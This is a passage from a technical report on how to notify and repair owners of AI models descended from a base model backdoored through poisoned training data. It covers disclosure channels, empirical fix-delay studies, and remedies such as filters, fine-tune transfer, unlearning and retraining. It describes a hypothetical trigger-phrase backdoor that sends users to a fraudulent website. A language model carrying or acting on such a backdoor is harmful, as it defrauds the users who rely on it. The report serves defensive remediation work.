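Publishers of downloadable weights usually know only how many times the weights were downloaded, unless they ask for contact details before the download, as LAION now does for its cleaned dataset.

| Route | Whom it can reach | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory database and bills of materials | Anyone who checks, including the hospital | Owners with no bill, or one that doesn't reach back to D |
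| Notice on the hub page | Visitors | Automatic downloads and people who already have the files |
| Hub message to owners | Owners of declared descendants | Undeclared descendants and people who only download |
| Search of public code | Developers who name the model in their code | Private projects |
| API provider's email | The provider's customers | People who use the customers' products |

The lab should use several of these methods at once, because each misses different people. Only the first is likely to reach the hospital, so adding model hubs to OSV's list would be a small but unusually valuable change.

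### Coordinated disclosure, and objections to it

A public advisory comes after somebody has found a flaw and told whoever can fix it. Under the CVE rules for software, a supplier that is a numbering authority and finds a flaw in something upstream must notify the upstream supplier and, if that supplier is also an authority, let it assign the number. So if the company discovered the backdoor and both it and the lab were authorities, the company would have to tell the lab and let the lab assign the number. The rules don't require the lab to find the volunteer or the hospital, so those two have to watch the public list.

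*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a flaw-reporting system designed for AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, and AI companies would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it may concern. *FLARE-AI* develops this last idea into a proposal for a shared reporting system. For the example family, a coordinator could take the lab's report, look up B's descendants and forward the report to their owners. This would probably work well for companies with security teams, and less well for a hobbyist who hasn't logged in for a year.

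Early notice could help attackers. Software maintainers often agree to keep a flaw secret until they have a fix. That is much harder for a model, because retraining B may take months, every descendant then needs its own repair, and the lab can't tell thousands of strangers about the flaw and still keep it secret. Releasing a corrected dataset would also reveal the flaw, because anyone who compares the old D with the new one will find 250 missing documents that all contain the same phrase. LAION could hide its suspect links among tens of millions of other deletions, but a repeated phrase would be easier to spot.

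However, whoever planted the backdoor already knows the phrase, so silence protects owners only from other attackers. The lab could promptly publish the advisory without the phrase and give the phrase to the hub in confidence. The hub could then test the public descendants and send each owner the result. The hospital could use the result for Q if its file has the same hash, though it would still need a private test under its own instructions. The lab would release the corrected D, and with it the phrase, after owners had had some time to respond.

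Publishers may also keep quiet because they fear being sued. The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues propose would help researchers who report flaws, but not labs that admit to them. Runway described its withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as planned maintenance, which shows how little a publisher can say when it withdraws a model. An outside authority can assign an identifier to a public flaw even if the supplier objects, which removes some of the benefit of silence. But if only the lab knows that B was trained on D, no outsider can link the two.

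Many flaws in behaviour have no clear boundary, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Every model gives in to some jailbreaks, whereas a version of scanreader either has the faulty code or doesn't. A report can partly solve this by defining the flaw with a test that specifies the exact model, the prompts, the settings, and the results for an unaffected model. The finding "B at commit 4e9a13b recommends the website for 92 of 100 prompts with the phrase, and for none without it" is about as clear as a range of version numbers.

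Someone would also have to decide how often a jailbreak must succeed before the weakness counts as a flaw, and no threshold is obviously correct. Alerts are therefore better reserved for flaws with an identifiable cause, such as poisoned documents, a tampered file or a known set of wrong labels. Developers can publish ordinary jailbreak success rates as test scores, so buyers can compare models before choosing one.

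## How quickly do people act on alerts?

Even when an alert reaches the right owner, they may delay the repair or never start it. Hardly anyone has measured how long repairs to models take, but there is much better data on software. Public package collections such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and Maven (Java) keep the date of every release, so researchers can work out when each package stopped using a flawed version of another.

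### Three delays that look alike

Suppose scanreader's maintainers introduced its flaw in March 2020 with version 2.0. A researcher found it in January 2025 and told the maintainers privately. They published a fix and an advisory together in February 2025, and the supplier of the hospital's appointment system installed the fix that September.

The maintainers fixed this flaw about a month after they learned of it, and the fix was ready on the day the public heard. The supplier then took another seven months to respond. Only those seven months measure how quickly anyone downstream responded to an alert, though it would also be accurate to say that the flaw took four years and 11 months to fix.

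Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, took a random sample of 1,077,946 npm packages, traced everything the packages depend on, and looked for known flaws. The median time from the upload of the first vulnerable version to a fix was four years and 11 months. The researchers describe this as the time it takes to fix a vulnerable package, which makes the maintainers sound extremely slow, but probably nobody knew about the flaw for most of that time. The median time from upload to publication of the flaw was longer, at five years and 11 months. A fix was available before publication for 83% of the flaws, and the median fix came 19 days before publication.

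(It may seem odd that the two medians are a year apart when the typical gap is 19 days. Some maintainers fixed a flaw years before anyone published it, perhaps without realising that it affected security, and those cases pull the medians apart.)

For Maven, *Chasing the Clock* (Rabbi, Champa and colleagues, 2025) also measures fix times from the first vulnerable release. Across 1,411 libraries with known flaws, the average time to a fix ranged from 1,433 days for critical flaws to 1,662 days for minor ones. Fixes came somewhat faster in libraries with frequent releases. They came slightly slower in popular libraries, although the paper's conclusion states the opposite.

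Rabbi and colleagues cite a study of PyPI by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, which found that flaws often went unnoticed for more than three years and that maintainers fixed 41% of them only after disclosure. In Robinson and colleagues' npm data, about 10% of flaws were fixed only after disclosure, and another 7% had no fix. Python developers were therefore more likely than npm developers to hear about a flaw before they could install a fix. Owners of AI models may often be in the same position, because a lab can't retrain a large model in the few weeks that usually separate a private warning from public disclosure.

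The long hidden period also makes lineage harder to trace. If the poison in D went unnoticed for five years, people would have spent those years building on B, and an alert would depend on ancestry records up to five years old. Some of the parents named in those records would no longer be on the hub.

### Counting repairs that haven't happened yet

Researchers also have to decide how to count packages that nobody has repaired. Leaving them out makes repair look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the ones still open. A survival curve includes these packages for as long as researchers can observe them, and shows the share still unrepaired after each length of time.

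Suppose a lab releases a corrected model and tracks ten models derived from the old one. Owners repair two of them on day 10. On day 30, three owners make their models private, so the lab can no longer check them. Owners repair one more on day 40 and two on day 90, and when the study ends on day 120, two remain unrepaired.

The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together the shares that stay unrepaired at each repair date tᵢ up to time t:

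S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of models repaired on that date, and nᵢ is the number still unrepaired and under observation just before it.

| Day | Unrepaired and observed | Repaired that day | Share still unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 × 4/5 = 0.64 |
| 90 | 4 | 2 | 0.64 × 2/4 = 0.32 |

The median time to repair is 90 days, the first day on which the curve is at or below one half. Averaging only the five completed repairs would have given 48 days. The method assumes that owners who drop out of the data repair their models at the same rate as everyone else, which is doubtful if they dropped out because they lost interest.

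Robinson and colleagues used survival curves, while Rabbi and colleagues calculated separate averages for fixed and unfixed flaws. Critical flaws with a fix had taken an average of 1,433 days to get one, but those without a fix had already been open for an average of 3,844 days, so the first figure alone understates how long fixes take.

### Most npm packages update at once or not for a long time

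*Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2023) has the best measurements of how long downstream packages take to adopt a fix. The study matched 458 flaws in npm packages with 201,027 other packages that had installed a vulnerable version. Upstream maintainers released a fix 1.17 days after disclosure on average, and only four fixes took more than a day. Downstream packages took another 192.5 days on average to adopt the fix.

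The true downstream average is higher than the measured one because 74,909 of the packages still had not adopted a fix when the data ended in January 2020. The team could count their delay only up to that date.

Yet the median downstream delay was zero days, because most packages could accept the fix without anyone doing anything. An npm package can state a range of versions it will accept. For example, `^1.2.3` allows any later version that begins with 1. The team counted a fix as adopted as soon as the range allowed it, so the median doesn't measure how quickly developers read the advisory and acted on it.

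Only 546 packages adopted a fix between two days and two weeks after its release, roughly when one would expect a conscientious developer to respond to an alert. In this data, then, good results came mostly from rules that developers had set beforehand, and there is little sign that people reacted promptly to news.

Javan Jafari and colleagues then trained a program to predict which packages would be fast. Narrow version ranges were the strongest sign of a slow package. More than 30% of fixes arrived in releases that also added features or broke compatibility, so developers who automatically accepted only small patches missed them. Older packages were also slower, probably because many no longer had an active maintainer. Packages that released new versions more often were faster, but the benefit levelled off at about one release every four months.

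Delays were also shorter for more serious flaws, which suggests that at least some developers read the severity ratings and act on them.

### Each layer of dependency adds months

A developer whose program uses scanreader directly can install the fix straight away. If the program uses scanreader only through another library, the developer usually has to wait for that library to update. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues measured this delay in Maven in *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025), using 2,676 flaws and 132,235 projects. Level 0 is the flawed library, level 1 is a project that uses it directly, and so on.

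| Level | Median days until a clean release | Median days between the last vulnerable release and the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 62 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 334 | 40 |
| 3 | 355 | 41 |
| 5 | 676 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,822 | 41 |

On average, each extra level added about six months. The hospital's private deployment P is three levels below B (through F and Q), so the hospital would wait about a year if models followed the same pattern.

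Przymus and colleagues conclude that the delay accumulates as the fix moves down the chain, because the single-level delay in the right-hand column hardly changes with depth. That is broadly right, but the average single-level delays from level 0 to level 10 sum to only 915 days, while the average total at level 10 is 2,075. The single-level delay covers only the time between a project's last vulnerable release and its first clean one, so a project could publish new versions with the old library for two years and still have a short delay. Some of the missing time probably comes from projects like this, whose developers were active and could have updated but didn't.

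The 65 days at level 0 also shouldn't be compared with the 1.17 days in npm. One passage in the paper measures the delay from when a flaw is introduced, and another from when it is published. If the delay starts at publication, discarding every case in which the fix came before publication, as the team did, would make maintainers look much slower than they are, because those cases are the great majority in npm. The increase from level to level is more reliable than the figure in any single row.

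### Updates that developers don't want

A developer may have good reasons to delay installing a fix. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) examined 231 npm releases that contained a security fix. The median fix was ten lines long, but the median release changed 219 lines. In 92% of the releases, at most one change in seven was related to the flaw. A developer who wants the fix has to accept the unrelated changes too, and check that nothing has broken.

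Updates do sometimes break the software that depends on them. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (Mens and Decan, 2024) reviews a study by Venturini and colleagues in which 11.7% of updates to npm dependencies caused incompatibilities, and 44% of the incompatible updates were supposed to be compatible. Maintainers could help by also adding the fix to older versions, but they seldom do, even when many people still use those versions.

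GitHub's Dependabot is meant to reduce the work of updating. It watches a project's dependencies and proposes updates that the developer only has to approve. Mens and Decan report a study by He and colleagues, which found that projects fell less far behind on updates after adopting it. But it recommended too many incompatible updates, and developers thought it sent too many notifications. The alerts also may not have caused the improvement, since a project that turns on Dependabot may have just decided to take updates more seriously and might have caught up anyway.

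An earlier tool, Greenkeeper, had similar trouble. Rombaut and colleagues analysed 93,196 issues it had opened on GitHub and found that it raised many false alarms and created a lot of extra work.

Dependabot can usually identify the exact version of a library that a project uses. An alert about a model will often warn only that the model is possibly affected, and the sender may have inferred the model's ancestry from a statistical test. If developers already tire of Dependabot's alerts, they are unlikely to have much patience with these less certain ones.

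### Heartbleed: everyone knew, and an email still helped

None of these studies can show what effect an alert has, because they don't show what owners would have done without one. Measuring that effect requires an experiment in which some owners, chosen at random, get the alert later or not at all.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites use to encrypt connections, and it let attackers read parts of a server's memory. It was disclosed on 7 April 2014 and heavily publicized. The 100 most popular websites had all fixed it within 48 hours. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable two days after disclosure and 3.1% in early June. Nearly all the improvement came in the first two weeks.

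Three weeks after the disclosure, researchers who had been scanning the internet looked up contact addresses for the networks that still had vulnerable servers. They randomly split the 4,648 contacts into two groups and emailed the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May.

| Time after the first emails | Emailed | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

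The percentages are for contacts who had repaired at least one server on their list, so some still had many left to repair. The email increased the share by 12.7 percentage points in eight days. The second group caught up after receiving its emails, and both groups levelled off at around 57%. The experiment can't show how many of the second group would eventually have repaired a server without an email.

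More than three-quarters of contacts never replied, but many of them repaired servers anyway, so silence is weak evidence that an alert has failed. Seventeen people answered a short survey, and all of them had known about Heartbleed and acted on it before the email arrived. They mostly said that servers were still vulnerable because they had missed them or didn't control them. For these people, the useful part of the email was the list of servers. Similarly, a lab would probably do more good by telling users "your model F descends from B" than by announcing again that B has a backdoor.

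Heartbleed could have leaked the secret keys behind a site's security certificate, so website owners needed to install the fix and also get new certificates with new keys. In the month after disclosure, 73% of vulnerable servers got the fix, but only 10% of vulnerable sites replaced their certificates, and 14% of those reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless. An owner who replaces B but keeps a dataset that B wrote would be making the same mistake, because B's flaw may already have compromised the dataset.

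Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, also received heavy publicity when it was disclosed in December 2021, yet vulnerable copies were still in use years later. Many programs contained Log4j only because another library used it, so their developers could hear about the flaw without knowing that their own software had it. Even once they knew, they might have to wait for someone else to update that library.

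### Who should send the message, and to whom?

In January 2016 another team tried several ways of reaching the owners of 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most of the sites ran WordPress, a popular publishing system, and had flaws that an available update fixed. The other 925 had flaws, probably unknown to their owners, in scripts specific to each site. The team randomly assigned the sites to five groups, sent one message and up to two reminders, and checked the sites about a month later.

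| Recipient of the message | WordPress sites repaired | Sites with script flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Standard email addresses at the site | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered contact for the domain | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Security coordinators, such as national response teams | 25.9% | 16.8% |

Many owners of WordPress sites were updating anyway, and the messages raised the repair rate by only about 2.5 percentage points. Hardly anyone in the control group repaired the script flaws, and the messages increased that rate about sixfold. Alerts seem to matter most when owners have no other way to find out about a flaw. A model built from another model or dataset with an undisclosed flaw is much more like the sites with script flaws.

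The sixfold increase is slightly too high. Nine of the repaired sites shared a script from one outside vendor, who fixed it for all of them on the same day, and by chance none of the nine was in the control group. Without them, the repair rate among notified sites would have been about 11% instead of 13%. This also shows how a message to one downstream user can reach a supplier, whose fix then helps people who never received the message.

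The team sent 35,832 reports but could confirm that only 5.8% had reached someone. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. That rate might not hold if more owners read the reports, because people who open emails about security may be unusually careful. One hosting provider responded by threatening to sue the researchers' university, and others told their customers to fix the flaws quickly or lose their sites.

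*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared different messages as well as different recipients. The researchers notified thousands of parties about problems such as exposed industrial control systems and machines that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Writing directly to a network's registered contact, with the details in the message, worked best. But most recipients did nothing, those who acted often repaired only part of the problem, and repeating the message didn't help. The reminders in the website experiment also had little visible effect.

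*Make notifications great again* tested warnings about badly configured nameservers, the machines that direct visitors to the right server for a web address. It reports that writing to the nameservers' operators worked better than writing to their customers, although the customers arguably had more to lose. A demonstration of the flaw did no better than an ordinary message. Evidence on who should send the warning is less settled. *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, which describes an experiment with the owners of 581 compromised German websites, notes that earlier results on senders and wording are often inconsistent.

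For the example family, this suggests that the lab should first email the company, which can repair F, and include the affected commit and the test instructions. The lab should still warn the company's customers, but it shouldn't rely on them to press the company for a repair.

A stronger option is to block people from using a vulnerable system until they fix it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied this approach, called quarantine, because ordinary notices had produced disappointing results. A model hub could similarly block downloads of a flagged model until its owner responds. That would get the owner's attention, but it would be harsh for a model that may not be affected, and users could get around it by uploading their own copies, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

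### Flagged models in public code

The closest evidence on AI models comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who searched public code for flagged models. They found 3,757 of the 16,977 models on their list, or 22%. They also found 657 in Spaces, the small web applications hosted on Hugging Face, and 68 in projects that distribute software packages. The 419 models that declared a flagged model as their parent had 22,963 downloads in total.

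The data from Nguyen and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that developers keep adopting these models despite the warnings. The data are a snapshot with no dates, so a developer may have written the code years before the scanner flagged the model. Automatic downloads also don't show the flag, so many of these developers may never have seen a warning, and the 22% can't be treated as the share who ignored one.

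A model's name in a file also doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The model with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automatic testing. The most widely used real model, which appeared in 449 projects, classifies text as positive or negative.

Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at 1,156 Python files, excluding tests. They found 554 places where the code loads a flagged model in a way that could matter for that model's flaw, and judged that 553 of them lacked the necessary protection. In 272 places, the developer had used a function with no protective setting. In another 261, the developer had either omitted the setting or switched it off. Nguyen and colleagues should have counted omitted and switched-off settings separately, because a program that omits the setting gets the library's default, which may be safe in newer versions.

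They also found no recurring pattern of code checking a model's origin or hash before loading it. This is fairly good evidence that many projects would be exposed if one of these files turned out to be malicious, but much weaker evidence of how their developers would respond to a warning.

Nobody knows, either, whether the owners of the declared children saw the parent's flag before they started, saw it later, or never saw it. Even if an owner did know about the flag, the child may have been safe to keep, because some flaws affect only a file that the owner may already have replaced.

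Researchers could run a better study using public records. GitHub keeps a dated history of changes to code, so they could note when a scanner flagged each model, follow every project that used it, and measure how long the model's name stayed in the code. They could compare the results with those for unflagged models of similar age and popularity, because developers drop old models for many other reasons. For a small set of serious flaws, they could also email a random half of the developers first and the rest later, as the Heartbleed researchers did.

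### Why models may be slower, and where they could be faster

Most of npm's quick repairs were automatic, and the biggest disadvantage for models is that many of their repairs can't be. If the lab replaces B's files, a program that loads B by name without pinning a commit will normally get the new ones, so B's direct users could get the correction very quickly. But no version range can bring the correction into F, Q or P, which their owners have to replace one after another.

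Maintenance is another factor in how quickly people act. Javan Jafari and colleagues found that packages with fewer than about three releases a year tended to be slow to act. On Hugging Face, only about 8% of models changed substantially during the four months that Chen and colleagues observed. Many of the others may be finished and need no changes, but finished models often have no one maintaining them.

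The repair can also stop at each additional owner. Suppose, for illustration, that the company, the volunteer and the hospital each have a 40% chance of acting, the same as the website owners who read their reports. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all three act would be 0.4³, or about 6%. They wouldn't be independent in practice, since a volunteer is more likely to act once a corrected F exists. But a decent response rate for each owner can still leave few people at the end of the chain with a repaired model.

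Models do have some advantages over software packages. A company that offers a flawed model only through an API can replace it for every customer in one step, while an npm maintainer has to wait for thousands of separate projects to update. Flaws may also be concentrated enough that a few good alerts would reach many of the affected users. In Robinson and colleagues' npm data, 23 flaws accounted for half of all cases, and the ten largest families on Hugging Face contain nearly a third of its connected models. Someone could check those families by hand and write to the owners personally.

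Switching models may also be easier than switching libraries. A program that calls scanreader depends on the exact names of its functions, but many language models accept and return ordinary text. If the volunteer doesn't answer, the hospital could install an unrelated model that week, though it would have to test the model on the hospital's own work first.

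## How can an affected model be repaired?

Suppose the company tests F, the model it fine-tuned from B, and F recommends the fraudulent website whenever a prompt contains the trigger phrase. The company's options depend largely on what it saved when it made F. The table lists these options roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | What the owner needs | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
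| Show that the flaw is absent | The exact file, its usual instructions and a test for the flaw | Enough clean tests, or records showing that the flaw never got in |
| Filter prompts or answers | A description of the flaw that a program can match | Trigger tests on the whole system, and a count of harmless requests blocked |
| Replace a faulty file, such as a chat template | The corrected file | Inspect the text that the running system assembles |
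| Return to an earlier version | A saved copy from before the flaw | The same tests on the old version |
| Move the fine-tune's weight changes to a corrected base | The old base, the fine-tuned model and the corrected base | Trigger tests and ordinary quality tests |
| Repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected base | Training data, code and settings | Trigger tests and ordinary quality tests |
| Unlearn the bad data | Examples of what to remove and what to keep | Fine-tune the model further, then test again |
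| Retrain from clean data | All the data with its sources, the code and preferably checkpoints | Search the new data for the flaw, then test the model |
| Withdraw the model | A public page and, ideally, users' contact details | Search for remaining copies |

### Repairs that don't touch the weights

If F had passed, the company would only have needed to publish the result and the test prompts, so that the volunteer could run the same tests on Q.

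A filter is the quickest response to a known trigger. The hospital could block every prompt that contains the phrase and every answer that contains the website's address, without waiting for anyone upstream. But the backdoor stays in the weights, and a misspelling or translation that the filter misses may still trigger it. Anyone who downloads the model gets the backdoor without the hospital's filter. Filters also do little about wrong labels, which leave no phrase to block.

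Going back to an earlier version works if the company has a copy of F that it made before the poison entered D. The company needs to have saved the file itself, because an owner can delete old versions from a hub. The old version may bring back problems that the company has since fixed.

### How a corrected chat template reached quantized copies

A chat template is easy to replace, but each quantized copy of a model carries its own. Even Google's own repositories for its Gemma 4 language models needed separate template changes. The change history of the 31-billion-weight model, as recorded by Palo Alto Networks (2026), includes at least three template fixes after release. In *fix*, lucianommartins separately proposed one of the same fixes on the page of a smaller Gemma 4 model. That fix corrected how the template wrote empty values and made it report badly formed tool requests.

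According to Palo Alto Networks, Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, added Google's update to one of its copies on 24 July 2026. Red Hat also had to change its copy, where bdellabe submitted nine new lines in *Update chat_template.jinja*. The submission had no description, so users couldn't learn from it what had been wrong. People who had already downloaded a copy needed to download it again, advice that *Critical Unsloth Gemma-4 Chat Template Updates for Tool Calling* passed on from a Reddit forum.

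Unsloth's change notes credit Google but don't explain how Unsloth heard about the update. It is clearer how the news spread in an older case involving Command R, a language model from Cohere, where a volunteer told quantizers about a new chat template by posting on their pages. In *Update chat template*, the volunteer, CISCai, asked one quantizer for the new template, writing, "I know it's a bit of a pain", and the quantizer promised to update as soon as possible. CISCai posted the same request on another quantizer's page, with a script that replaced the template without quantizing the model again.

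Sometimes the people who make copies of a model find the flaw. Willison (2025) reports in *11th January 2025* that Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth found errors in the chat template and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) of Microsoft's Phi-4 and published corrected GGUF files. An alert that treated every copy of Phi-4 as faulty would have wrongly included these corrected files.

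A corrected file may not solve the problem. A reply in the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* suggests that the service delivering Hugging Face models to Ollama had substituted a shortened template, although the quantized file probably contained the full one. The hospital should therefore inspect the text its software actually sends to the model. Training an adapter to compensate for a bad template is a poor alternative to fixing the template. A post in *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* recommends correcting the official repository first and then the quantized copies.

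### What it costs to replace the base

Repairing a backdoor in B's weights takes more work because the lab has to correct B before the company can repeat its fine-tuning. The lab's part costs far more than the company's.

For a rough comparison, suppose B has about 30 billion weights, F is a small adapter, and everyone has kept the necessary data and code. Suppose also that an H100, a chip widely used to train AI, rents for $2 an hour. The comparison leaves out staff time and the cost of preparing data.

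*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the cost of a 32-billion-weight model. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

1,024 × 56 × 24 ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million.

*CRANE* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800 steps of agent work using QLoRA, which trains an adapter while holding the base model in 4-bit form. Each run took 7.7 to 10.1 hours. A 10.1-hour run costs about $20 on one GPU, or $160 if it needs eight. Retraining the base model therefore costs at least 17,000 times as much as redoing the adapter.

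| Job | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Redo a small adapter | 10–81 | $20–160 |
| Redo a large language adaptation (SEA-LION) | 76,000 | $150,000 |
| Retrain Olmo 3 from a late checkpoint | 280,000 | $570,000 |
| Retrain Olmo 3 from the beginning | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |

The adapter in this example is unusually cheap. It learned from very few examples, and the Qwen model uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. Some derived models cost far more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 76,160 GPU-hours for a SEA-LION model, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama that its developers trained on another 200 billion tokens and then on millions of examples in English and Southeast Asian languages. (Some of those hours were on a newer chip, so $150,000 is probably too low.)

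The lab can avoid most of the cost of retraining if the bad data entered late and it kept a checkpoint from just before. Olmo 3's initial pretraining took about 44.5 days. The later pretraining stages, which include "midtraining" on selected data, took roughly 2.5 days, and post-training took nine. If the bad data first appeared in midtraining, the developers could repeat only the last 11.5 days or so, at about a fifth of the full cost. They might finish sooner, because they spent part of those nine days testing settings and now know which ones to use. But they would need records of which data they used at each stage.

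Waiting for the lab is a bigger problem for the company than the $20. If the company kept its training data and code, it could instead fine-tune an unrelated base model that same day. If it kept only the adapter, it couldn't switch, because the adapter fits only the old B.

### Moving a fine-tune to the corrected base

An owner who has lost the training data may still be able to reuse the result of the training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtract the old base's weights from the fine-tuned model's and add the difference to the new base. In the example family, this gives

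F_new = B_new + (F − B).

This requires only the weights of three models with the same structure, and no training. If all three are public, anyone could do it for a model whose owner has disappeared.

Lin and colleagues tried this with two versions of Llama, each with 8 billion weights. They took the changes that had turned Llama 3.0 into an assistant and added them to the Llama 3.1 base. The table gives accuracy in percent.

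| Test | Old assistant (3.0) | New base alone (3.1) | New base with the old changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 |

The new model did about as well as the old assistant, which is what an owner making a repair wants. It did much worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant at competition maths (29.9% against 50.3%), but Meta did new fine-tuning for that model. The method also left a Turkish fine-tune's score unchanged at 43.2%.

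Moving fine-tuning changes from one base model to another can fail badly when the two are too different. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 on maths problems and moved the changes between them. Moving changes between the last two checkpoints worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final one directly (77.1% against 75.5% on GSM8K). But changes from a much earlier checkpoint cut the final model's score from 65.5% without fine-tuning to 17.3%. Another round of fine-tuning raised the score to 78.7%, but that requires the training data again.

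Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the two bases are "linearly connected", which roughly means that models made by blending their weights also work well. If the lab retrains B from new random weights, the old and new versions will have almost uncorrelated weights, and simple addition will probably fail. Training the corrected B from a late checkpoint of the old one is more promising, but Lin and colleagues didn't test two versions that branched from the same checkpoint and then trained on different data.

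Developers can also prepare for a change of base model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes how to train adapters that still work on a later version. Across seven base models, these adapters performed up to 30% better after the switch than ordinary adapters moved without retraining. This won't help the company now if it trained its adapter in the usual way.

These experiments measured only performance on tasks, so they do not show that moving a fine-tune to a new model removes the old model's flaws. Subtracting B should remove most of what F inherited from it, but the difference F − B still contains everything the company's own training added. If the company fine-tuned on S, the synthetic dataset that B generated, any flaw F learned from S would move to the new model too. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes another transfer method that needs no further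 training or data, and warns that developers must keep validating the updated models.

### Why unlearned material can come back

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data from a finished model without retraining it from the beginning. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) explains that developers need a forget set, containing what the model should lose, and a retain set, containing what it should keep. In a common version, the developer adjusts the weights θ to reduce

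L_retain(θ) − λL_forget(θ),

where each L measures the model's error on one set and λ controls how strongly to push for forgetting. The model gets worse on the forget set while the first term limits the damage elsewhere. The lab could use the 250 poisoned documents as its forget set, but the company couldn't unless the lab shared them.

Methods of this type cost much less than retraining, but the results are often superficial. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that they tend to suppress knowledge but leave it in the weights. The knowledge can reappear when someone uses an adversarial prompt or fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

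That second weakness is a serious problem for downstream owners because they fine-tune models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment by Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning on unrelated subjects like chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. The lab could unlearn the poison, test B and find nothing, and the company could then bring the poison back by training on ordinary support chats.

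Fine-tuning can restore unlearned information even if owners avoid data on related topics. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that topic explains only part of the effect and that similar sentence structure also matters, so it proposes paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning. Image generators have the same weakness. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on unrelated concepts restored one that developers had erased.

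*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Unlearning may make a model less likely to give answers that reveal the unwanted knowledge, without changing what those answers would contain. Later training can make those answers likely again. The theory covers knowledge learned during fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly explain a flaw that B picked up in pretraining.

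Checking whether unlearning worked is hard. Extracting the forgotten material with an attack doesn't prove that it was still in the model, because *SoK* notes that one powerful attack can make a model produce knowledge it has never seen. A fair test needs a comparison with a model that never had the bad data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* therefore gives the same further training to the unlearned model and to one retrained without the data, using small models of linked facts that take little compute to retrain. For B, the comparison model would cost $2.75 million, and a lab that had it would no longer need the unlearned one. The lab could run the comparison on a much smaller model, but it would then have to assume that B behaves the same way.

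Newer methods try to remove knowledge more thoroughly. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* describes one that finds the layers holding most of the unwanted knowledge and puts them back into the original model for further unlearning. But most of this research concerns facts or harmful knowledge, and a backdoor may be easier or harder to remove. For now, the lab could use unlearning to reduce the risk while it retrains B. It shouldn't mark B as fixed until it has fine-tuned the unlearned model on several ordinary datasets and repeated the trigger tests after each one.

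### Rebuilding the training data

Retraining helps only if the new data is free of the flaw. Olmo 3's developers dealt with a similar problem when they wanted to avoid data that Llama models had written or altered, because Llama 3's licence restricts the use of its output to improve other language models. A safety repair would also need records of which models wrote or altered the training data.

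In some cases they rebuilt a dataset with a different teacher. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that CraneMath follows the recipe of an earlier dataset, SwallowMath, but uses Qwen3 instead of Llama. CraneCode does the same for programming data with another Qwen model, and MegaMatt recreates the approach of MegaMath. This was possible because the recipes were available. If B wrote all of S, the lab could likewise make a clean S by giving the original prompts to an unaffected model, if it had kept those prompts.

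They took their reasoning data from a dataset called Llama-Nemotron, filtering out Llama's samples and keeping those from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Filtering takes less work than rebuilding, but it leaves less data and works only if each sample has a record of every model involved in making it. If S mixed B's output with another model's and had such records, the university could remove B's output and retrain M on the rest. Without the records, it would have to discard all of S or check each sample for the flaw.

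The Olmo 3 developers made these choices before training, so their experience doesn't show how much quality a finished model would lose if it were repaired this way. A new teacher can also bring its own flaws. Qwen models already shape many datasets, and replacing Llama with Qwen everywhere would make the next flaw in Qwen more widespread.

Owners also need their own copy of what they trained on, because public datasets change. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that someone had altered the dataset for reproducing one Olmo 3 model after training, replacing some documents with a note that they had been removed. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets contains placeholders that a script fills with examples from other people's datasets. If those people delete their data, nobody can rebuild the full set from the public files. (Illegal images are an obvious exception to keeping a copy. There, a developer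 should keep only fingerprints and a record of where the images appeared.)

### When to withdraw a model

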